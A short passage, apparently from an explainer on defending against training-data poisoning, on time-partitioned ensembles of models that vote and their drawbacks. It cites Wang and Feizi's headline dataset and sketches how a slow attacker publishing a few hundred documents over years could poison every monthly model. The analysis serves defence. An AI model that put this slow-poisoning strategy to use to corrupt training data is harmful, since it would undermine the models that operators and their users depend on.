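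Dividing data by time also has a drawback. Wang and Feizi built their test from 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months, and most news categories appeared in only some of them. A model trained on an old month may have had no examples of a newer category, yet its vote counts as much as any other model's. Including more old models protects against longer attacks but makes the vote less up to date.

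Time limits are hardest to justify when the attacker needs very little data. Someone who wants 250 documents in a training set could publish one a week for almost five years without attracting much attention. The attack would then affect all 24 monthly models in the example. A limit on the number of poisoned documents would describe this attacker better. A time limit suits an attacker who can publish millions of documents but expects the operator to notice within a month.
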